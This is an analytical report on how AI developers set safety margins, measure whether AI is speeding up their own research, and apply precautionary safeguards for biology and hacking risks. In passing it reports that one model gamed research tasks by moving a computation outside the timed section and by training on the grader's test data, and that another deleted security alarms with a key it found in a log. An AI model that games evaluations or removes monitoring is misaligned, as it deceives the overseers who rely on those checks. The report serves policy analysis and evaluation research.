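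Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as loss. If a new model reaches the loss that the old method would have reached with four times the computing power, effective compute has grown fourfold, whether the gain came from more chips or from better algorithms.

The margin had to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose the dangerous level is 6 units of effective compute and the warning level is 1. In the worst case, a model is just below 1 unit at one test and triggers no warning. The next test, at almost 4 units, triggers it. Effective compute still has to grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, so training can continue while the testers finish their work.

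After a warning, Anthropic would activate the safeguards for the next level if they were ready, and continue training. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and investigate. If the warning had come too early, the company would have to write new tests and update its policy before resuming. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would have to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and its leaders would consider deleting them. The company also promised to forecast each model's abilities before training, but only to inform executives and the board.

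In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. It planned to design early-warning tests that a model would pass before it came within a factor of six, or three months of fine-tuning, of a Critical Capability Level. This guaranteed a margin only as large as the interval between tests. A model that narrowly failed one of these tests could reach the critical level just as the next round began, leaving no time for the testing itself.

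OpenAI's 2023 framework called for a test at every doubling, while Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase. SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk, welcomed the shorter interval in comments it prepared for OpenAI. It noted that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase covers about 86% of a fivefold one, so almost the whole change could happen between two of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic thought that more dangerous models might call for a test at every doubling.

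### How long a margin lasts

Companies need months to build safeguards, so they have to convert these multiples into time. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a margin of m lasts 12 × ln(m)/ln(g) months. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, two such years would fit into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold. In 2024, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had actually grown about 35-fold a year on average since 2018, combining 4.2-fold growth in computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after pretraining.

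| Growth in effective compute per year | Sixfold margin | Fourfold margin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 7.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 35-fold | 6.0 months | 4.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 81-fold | 4.9 months | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |

The last column shows the time left for testing in the worst case under Anthropic's first policy. Even the longest margin in the table is too short to build strong safeguards from scratch, which took Anthropic more than a year. The company could use the margin to decide when to stop training, but a company that wanted to avoid stopping had to start work on the safeguards well before any warning.

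The table shows the trend from one model to the next, but a margin can run out much faster during a single training run. For example, suppose a 120-day run uses its chips at a steady rate and ends with ten times the effective compute of the previous model, which was just below the warning level. The new model matches the old one's effective compute on day 12. It reaches four times that amount on day 48, when the scheduled test gives the warning, and it reaches the dangerous level on day 72. The company has 24 days between the warning and the dangerous level to finish testing and decide what to do. The ideal in Anthropic's second policy was about a month.

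Real training runs are less regular. Anthropic noted that a partly trained model may lack abilities that later fine-tuning will bring out, and that its performance may be lower than expected for the computing power used so far. The company planned to fine-tune these partly trained models before testing them.

### Designing a test that gives early warning

To use a margin like this, a company has to convert a multiple of computing power into a score on a test. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic tried to do this for autonomous replication, a model's ability to obtain resources, copy itself and avoid shutdown. The policy listed five placeholder tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. One was to write a simple computer worm that spreads to poorly protected machines. Another was to train an open language model to insult anyone who asked for its birthday and otherwise behave normally.

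The model had ten tries at each task and needed to succeed only once to pass it. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would therefore pass about 65% of the time. Anthropic set the threshold for a warning low, at half of the tasks passed, to create the safety margin.

Anthropic also tried to allow for better elicitation. It budgeted about $1,000 per attempt, roughly the cost of an expert's working day, and trained the tested model to be helpful so that refusals would not hide its abilities. It also treated a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of its training cost could make it dangerous. This left some margin for abilities that users, or someone who had stolen the weights, might discover later.

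None of this established whether a model that passed half the tasks would need two, six or twenty times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. That depends on how quickly scores rise with effective compute. Suppose a score of 80% marks the dangerous level, and scores have been rising by 25 points with every tenfold increase in effective compute. A sixfold increase then adds about 19 points, so a warning at about 60% gives the intended sixfold margin. If scores instead rise by 50 points per tenfold increase between 60% and 80%, the same warning leaves a margin of only 2.5 times. A model tested at fourfold intervals could then be well past the dangerous level before anyone saw a warning. Companies cannot use loss to determine the margin, because it does not reliably predict dangerous abilities.

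In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict that margin with its techniques. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary."

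That reassurance is limited, because a margin matters most when abilities do not improve smoothly. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz raised the same concern about OpenAI's policy of learning from one release to the next. He thought the policy's biggest danger was that developers might not anticipate a sudden change in exactly the most dangerous situations.

### What replaced the numbers

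The second version of Anthropic's policy, published alongside this review, kept the fourfold interval but dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic said the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a margin it needed. The new version also extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late and had found that the quarterly deadline led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

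The longer interval seemed to have little downside at the time. Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after pretraining were worth a threefold gain per year, which would amount to about 1.7-fold in six months, compared with 1.3-fold in three. But Anthropic made this estimate before developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2025.

In place of the fixed margin, Anthropic's staff had to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. They had to account for the possibility that someone would steal the model or fine-tune it in the months after testing, and informally forecast how much its results would improve before the next full round of tests. Anthropic hoped to make these forecasts reliable enough to use in judging risks, which implies they were not yet that reliable. If a model was only just below a threshold,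 the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit the increase to less than fourfold before the next safeguards were in place.

As an early warning for automated research, Anthropic first tested whether a model could carry out a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that could not do this was presumably far from replacing a researcher. This checkpoint does not require estimating ability from computing power, but nobody knows in advance how long models will take to get from these tasks to automated research.

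Google DeepMind (2025) removed its figures in the second version of its framework that February. It promised to test its most powerful models "regularly" and to test any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability. It kept the early-warning tests and tied them to its alert thresholds.

Under the current version, Google DeepMind fully assesses a new model before first releasing it outside the company. It runs a quicker check on later versions of the model that have had further training, based on factors such as their size, origin and general benchmark scores, and sometimes adds short automated versions of the early-warning tests. If a version has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for its safety, the company repeats the full assessment before releasing it. Expert opinion can also factor into the alert threshold. Google DeepMind still refers to a "safety buffer" but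 no longer gives its size.

Relying less on computing power to trigger tests made technical sense. OpenAI explained in April 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed tests it could run more frequently. A trigger tied to pretraining would miss many of these improvements. Anthropic had used set time intervals to account for them from the beginning, and in 2024 it still could not measure them precisely.

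Developers can also track a model's scores across snapshots from a single training run. Unlike a warning based on a single score, this shows how quickly an ability is improving. But the method stops working once scores reach the maximum, as many did for Mythos Preview.

A METR template keeps a numerical forecast for companies that have not yet reached the frontier. A company sets cautious limits on simple benchmarks and uses scaling laws to estimate how much training compute its models would need to exceed them. METR acknowledges that such benchmarks are only a rough substitute for tests of dangerous abilities. But they take few resources to run, and a company can use them on small models long before it trains a large one.

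### What became of the margins

The main sections of Anthropic's current policy set no compute interval for testing and no numerical margin. Only the Risk Report, due every three to six months, still follows a fixed schedule. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months. If it grows 81-fold a year, it increases ninefold in six months, which is more than the old sixfold margin. Releasing a "significantly more capable" model also requires an analysis, but Anthropic decides which models meet that description.

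These decisions have become harder to make. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its automated research threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage.

Losing the sixfold figure mattered less than it might seem, because Anthropic had never shown that all its tests provided such a margin, and keeping the figure could have given readers false confidence. The test intervals were more useful because the company could measure whether it kept to them. Anthropic could report that it had finished three days late because its policy set a deadline, which a promise to test "regularly" would not have done. Outsiders could never fully check the fourfold rule, since developers rarely publish their models'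 effective compute, but an auditor with access to the company's records could have.

The old intervals also adjusted automatically to the pace of progress. If effective compute grew faster, a model reached the fourfold mark and its next test sooner. Google DeepMind now says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for its current margin. Before that happens, someone at the company has to notice that progress has sped up and decide that the margin has become too small.

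## Measuring whether AI progress is speeding up

A company whose safety policy depends on detecting faster AI progress needs a way to measure the rate of progress. Anthropic has published the most detailed attempt, because its threshold for automated AI research depends on that rate. In April 2026, Anthropic found that its models had begun to improve faster and credited its human researchers. By November, outside evaluators who had worked inside the company thought that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

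### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic wants this threshold to give a warning early in the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research, before progress becomes extremely fast. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, under the policy then in force, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace.

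Anthropic expects that doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling headcount or individual productivity, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. It also wants to separate AI's contribution from that of new employees, better tools and more computing power, so it uses the overall pace mainly to rule out a problem. If progress has not sped up, AI is probably not accelerating it, and if it has, the company has to find out why. This reasoning could fail if AI's help made up for a slowdown from another cause, such as a shortage of chips.

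Anthropic has since reworded both conditions. Replacing the staff now counts even if the AI costs up to five times as much as they do. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version that took effect in July measures the doubling against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.

This baseline prevents Anthropic from comparing itself with a recent period in which AI was already helping. Automation only has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, which takes less evidence than proving that it was the cause. Because an expected doubling also counts, Anthropic could cross the threshold before measuring one.

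### Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

Anthropic used to rely largely on a set of research tasks to rule out that its models could automate research, but Mythos Preview beat top human performance on all of them. In one task it made a piece of chip software 399 times as fast, while Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 40 hours to reach 300 times. The model also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests, by moving a calculation outside the timed part of a program and by training a forecasting model on the grader's test data. Anthropic excluded those attempts from the scores and concluded that it could no longer use the tasks to show that a model was below the threshold for automated research.

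The company turned to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. The index uses item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare students who had answered different questions. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each benchmark a difficulty, d, on the same scale. The expected score is then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

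Here k determines how sharply scores rise as ability passes the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of k that best reproduce all the known scores. A model does not have to be tested on every benchmark, because the benchmarks it was tested on link it to other models.

Suppose k is 0.2. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models ten, twenty and thirty points stronger score 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The first ten points add 38 percentage points to the score and the last ten add less than 2, so at high scores a small error in the score leads to a large error in the estimated ability. To measure a strong model's ability precisely, the company needs benchmarks that the model still often fails.

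Anthropic's version, the AECI, draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Only a few models and tests connect the internal data with the public data, so AECI scores can't be compared with public ECI scores.

### How the breakpoint changes the result

To detect acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' AECI scores against time, keeping only those that set a new company record. It picks one model as the breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

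The ratio depends heavily on the breakpoint. Suppose a company's scores have been rising by 14 points a year, and then a new model gains 8 points in two months. The table compares the average rate over three possible later periods with the earlier trend.

| Later period | Gain | Rate per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2 months of the jump | 8 points | 48 points | 3.4 |
| 6 ordinary months, then the jump (8 months) | 15 points | 22.5 points | 1.6 |
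| The jump, then 12 ordinary months (14 months) | 22 points | 18.9 points | 1.3 |

The jump is the same in every row, but it looks more like the start of a faster trend when the breakpoint is late, because the period after the breakpoint then includes less ordinary progress. If later models return to the old trend, the ratio gradually falls back towards 1, so the company has to wait for more models to tell a lasting acceleration from a single good model.

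Anthropic's real figures varied in the same way. It tried three breakpoints, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the later line ran through only two models, released two months apart.

Anthropic also recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, to see how much the scores moved. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. The company considers its choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable choice could have made the model look stronger or weaker. The upward bend remained in Anthropic's checks, but the size of the bend varied considerably. Even the lowest of the three ratios was close to the doubling named in the threshold,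 so the decision depended on what had caused the bend.

### Why Anthropic denied an AI-caused doubling

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It based this conclusion mainly on its employees' daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one session, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, many of them repeats of identical code, trying to get a better measurement by chance. Of 18 employees surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it.

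Anthropic gave four further reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace. One was that its interviews suggested people had made the advances behind the bend without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details would reveal valuable research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

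The second reason is timing. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, with help from older models, so any acceleration caused by Mythos Preview itself would appear only in its successors. This is correct, but it also means that a low ratio could not have ruled out such an acceleration. To judge whether a model is about to double the pace of research, the company has to forecast what its researchers will achieve with it.

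Anthropic's third reason was that an increase in employee productivity does not speed up progress to the same degree. Technical staff reported getting about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as with no AI, though their answers varied widely and this figure is the geometric mean. Computing power still limits how many promising ideas they can test. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it saw.

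If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, Anthropic's estimate that a 40-fold gain in output is needed to double progress implies a power of about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75, which implies a power of about 0.40 and a doubling after a 5.6-fold gain. Both estimates started from the same survey result, but the threshold was a long way off in April by Anthropic's estimate and close by Greenblatt's.

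The survey result is uncertain because it came from an informal poll of 130 volunteers on the company's Slack, and Anthropic warned that quick reactions to such a question do not produce reliable figures. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its own survey. People may use AI to quickly do extra tasks that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing, which inflates estimates of speed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer. Under every standard economic model he tried, he found that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

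Finally, Anthropic followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it examined only positive claims, so this check could correct exaggerations but not find contributions that nobody had noticed.

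An outside test gave similar results. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished piece of machine learning research, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Finding and implementing those four would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. The model was short of time, but it also judged its ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. The task was unusually well suited to AI because it had a clear goal and quick feedback.

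### From Opus 4.7 to the August Risk Report

Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was close to the earlier trend, which Anthropic put at about 13.6 points a year in the Opus 4.7 system card. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. This is consistent with Mythos Preview being a one-off jump. However, Opus 4.7 came too soon afterward to show much about how Mythos Preview was affecting research. It also did not change the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not set a record.

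In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized the main evidence behind Anthropic's earlier assessment of Opus 4.6, a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

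The survey's wording could also have encouraged low answers. Employees were told at the start that their answers would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it had read only summaries of them.

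METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the Risk Report alone. METR also pointed out that AI could massively speed up research before replacing researchers, for example if it ran and analyzed every experiment while people chose the direction. It advised Anthropic to track earlier signs of acceleration, such as improvements in the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms.

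Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of July 15, including Mythos 5. According to a news story on Webull, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. It rated the risk from automated research as low and considered the threshold unmet, though it was less confident because its task-based tests could no longer measure further improvement. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model, Model 2, was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5 but did much better on whether it could substitute for researchers, so the index also seems to have missed some of the improvement.

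Anthropic was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the version METR received, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two". Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording implied a clearer answer than the evidence provided.

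METR published reviews of two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have justified the conclusion. Limited ability will stop being a reason for low risk as the models improve, and this will happen sooner if progress is speeding up.

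METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on November 5 and drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. Anthropic had found that the models of July 15 had not crossed the early warning threshold, but METR found it plausible that they had.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

On the same day, METR published the measurement that led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.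 METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

The team estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously had in two. The estimate includes more models from after October 2025 than Anthropic had in April, so a single jump affects it less. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate of about twice the old pace covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

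When METR added models from other developers to the calculation, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that computing power had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If both guesses are right, AI's contribution has grown while some of the original causes have faded. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

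The 80% figure shows how much the threshold's wording matters. If progress is 2.0 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the added 1.0, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI then speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than the doubling Anthropic denied in August. But the July wording is about whether the overall pace has doubled and whether automation is a plausible cause. On this reading, METR's central estimates reach the threshold or come very close. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

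Readers cannot check METR's attribution. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could list what it had seen but not describe it. Halfway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

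Reasoning models are another plausible explanation for the faster pace. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's scores on the public index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, after it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that acceleration, because agents were still too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may have gained the same benefit later. Epoch AI likewise found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, seemingly because of reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models, on top of a one-time jump.

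This explanation accounts well for when the acceleration began, and it is compatible with METR's own view of late 2025. Whether it also explains the pace a year later is less clear. A feedback loop should make progress keep accelerating, whereas a new training method could produce a steeper but straight line. Anthropic has released too few models since the break to distinguish the two. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the data quite well.

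Future measurements may not settle the question, because Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy for its models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' research abilities are also becoming harder to measure as they improve. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This finding matters even if the current ratio is below two, because Anthropic's threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

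### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is High for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. The High threshold tests productivity, which Anthropic does not accept as a measure of progress.

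OpenAI's second Critical test is much harder to meet than Anthropic's. An improvement that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take 10 weeks at the doubled pace in Anthropic's test, but 4 weeks at the fivefold pace in OpenAI's. A higher bar makes some sense, because reaching OpenAI's can force a halt in development. But by the time OpenAI could confirm that the fivefold pace had lasted three months, it would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the old pace. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and relies on the test for a superhuman researcher for earlier warning.

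Google DeepMind's first Critical level for AI research requires that a substantial acceleration has already happened, but the company doesn't define "substantial" with a number. The 2025 version of its framework had a further level for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

Both companies have also published data on how AI performs in their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data with the task lengths that benchmark trends predict models can handle. At a success rate of 80%, the predicted lengths were 33 times those of the tasks models completed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trends predicted. METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same weakness, because it covers well-specified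 tasks and METR is unsure how far it applies to other work. Automating enough short tasks can still speed up research, so Naam's comparison does not rule out a doubling. But it gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind a reason to measure the speed of whole research projects, from the first idea to a tested improvement, as well as the length of the tasks they hand to AI.

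## Acting before a dangerous ability is proved

Anthropic and METR could not establish whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, and developers often face the same uncertainty about whether their models can help with weapons and hacking. They usually respond with a precautionary designation, which means they treat a model as if it had reached a threshold because tests cannot rule that out, apply its safeguards, and keep testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this, each after warning that the threshold was near. The best independent evidence, a randomized trial published in February 2026, suggests that mid-2025 AI models helped novices in the laboratory less than most experts had expected.

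### The costs of the two errors

If a company restricts a harmless model, it pays for extra computing and gets in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI, for example, trained ChatGPT Agent never to give detailed practical help with dual-use biology (research that could serve either medicine or weapons), so a vaccine researcher gets less help than the model could give. If a company misses a danger, someone may use its model to kill people. The company cannot take back instructions that a user has already copied, whereas it can relax a needless safeguard within days.

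This difference can justify acting on a small probability. Suppose safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units if the model is dangerous. They are then worth applying if the chance of danger is above 1%. If they would prevent a loss of only 5 units, the chance has to be above 20%. A company that waits for proof acts as if the two errors were about equally bad.

To leave the safeguards off in the first case, the company needs a test that can bring the probability that the model is dangerous below 1%. Suppose that probability starts at 10%, and dangerous models pass the test 95% of the time while harmless ones pass 20% of the time. If the model fails, the probability drops to 0.7%, and the company can release it without extra safeguards. If the model passes, the probability rises to about 35%. Now suppose models improve until the harmless ones also pass 95% of the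 time. The probability then stays at 10% whether the model passes or fails.

Biology tests have gone through this change. According to a researcher who helped run the randomized trial (METR, 2026), companies used to argue that their models were safe because they did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. That argument no longer worked by early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

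Under Anthropic's policy at the time, staff had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, so this kind of doubt was enough to require stronger safeguards.

### Anthropic activates ASL-3

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. But the model had improved somewhat on related tests, and the company warned that later models might soon reach the threshold. After the launch, Anthropic decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and expected to have to correct faults in the first version through use.

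That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May, about three months after the warning. Anthropic had still not determined whether the model needed ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus, and some outside testers found it fundamentally different from any model they had tried. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic did not consider it close to the threshold.

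Anthropic also ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *Claude 4*, a set of notes on the model, gives average scores of 25% without Claude and 63% with Opus 4, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. The improvement of 2.53 times was below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had set for acceptable risk.

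The measured improvement was below the limit of 2.8 times, but the trial was too small to show that the true improvement was also below it. If both averages were wrong by the full margin of error in opposite directions, the true improvement could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times. Both extremes are unlikely, but 2.8 is well within that range. Anthropic therefore had a reasonable basis for saying that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

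The main new safeguard was the real-time classifiers that Anthropic had still been developing in October 2024. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections, and paid outside researchers to report any they found. Vetted organizations could get exemptions from some of the blocking. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the large weight files and would be easier to catch.

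### OpenAI's warning about biology

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* announced that the company expected upcoming models to reach its High capability level in biology, but gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said only that "some of the successors" of o3 would reach that level. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

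The designation came 29 days later, on July 17, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated the model as High in biology while acknowledging that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The test results were mixed. The agent was better than earlier OpenAI models at finding errors in published laboratory protocols, but it scored below the median PhD scientist. It was no better than its predecessors at troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave it ten hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Experts who spent several hours with the agent found that it could greatly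 help people with laboratory experience, but also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI justified the designation on the grounds that small gains had accumulated. Its earlier models had already been close to High, and each recent improvement looked minor on its own. This is a sound reason for caution, because a company that compares each model only with the previous one could cross a threshold without seeing a large jump.

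OpenAI passed all the agent's traffic through two filters. A fast one picked out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether the answer could be shown to the user. On deliberately difficult examples, the second filter caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about 35% of its alarms were false. OpenAI chose these settings knowing they would sometimes block harmless uses. It also banned offending accounts and began building a program to give vetted researchers fuller answers.

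### OpenAI's warning about hacking

OpenAI first made its forecast about hacking in November 2025, when it rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold for hacking ability but expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". It gave a fuller warning on December 10 in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), and said it would plan and test as though each new model could be High. It pointed to results on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the hacker has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The best score had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI rated the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High as well, and repeated the forecast.

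On February 5, 2026, 57 days after the December warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests that a High model should pass. Failing any one of them could help rule out that a model had reached the threshold, but passing all three could not prove that it had. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, whereas GPT-5.2-Codex had not performed consistently enough to do so.

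GPT-5.3-Codex improved most clearly in simulated attacks on computer networks, where it succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. In one scenario it set off too many alarms, then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alarms, and finished the attack in a way the testers had not intended. OpenAI patched the gap, and the model failed that scenario in the final results.

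There was also evidence against the designation. The simulated networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested the model on a separate set of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High, which is much weaker than concluding that the model was High.

OpenAI restricted the use of its models for hacking less than for biology, because defenders of computer systems need many of the same techniques as attackers. Logged-in users kept access by default, but those who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity. Monitors also sent suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* predicted that this would affect only a very small share of traffic. In its August 2026 announcement about Astra, OpenAI cited the biology warning as a precedent.

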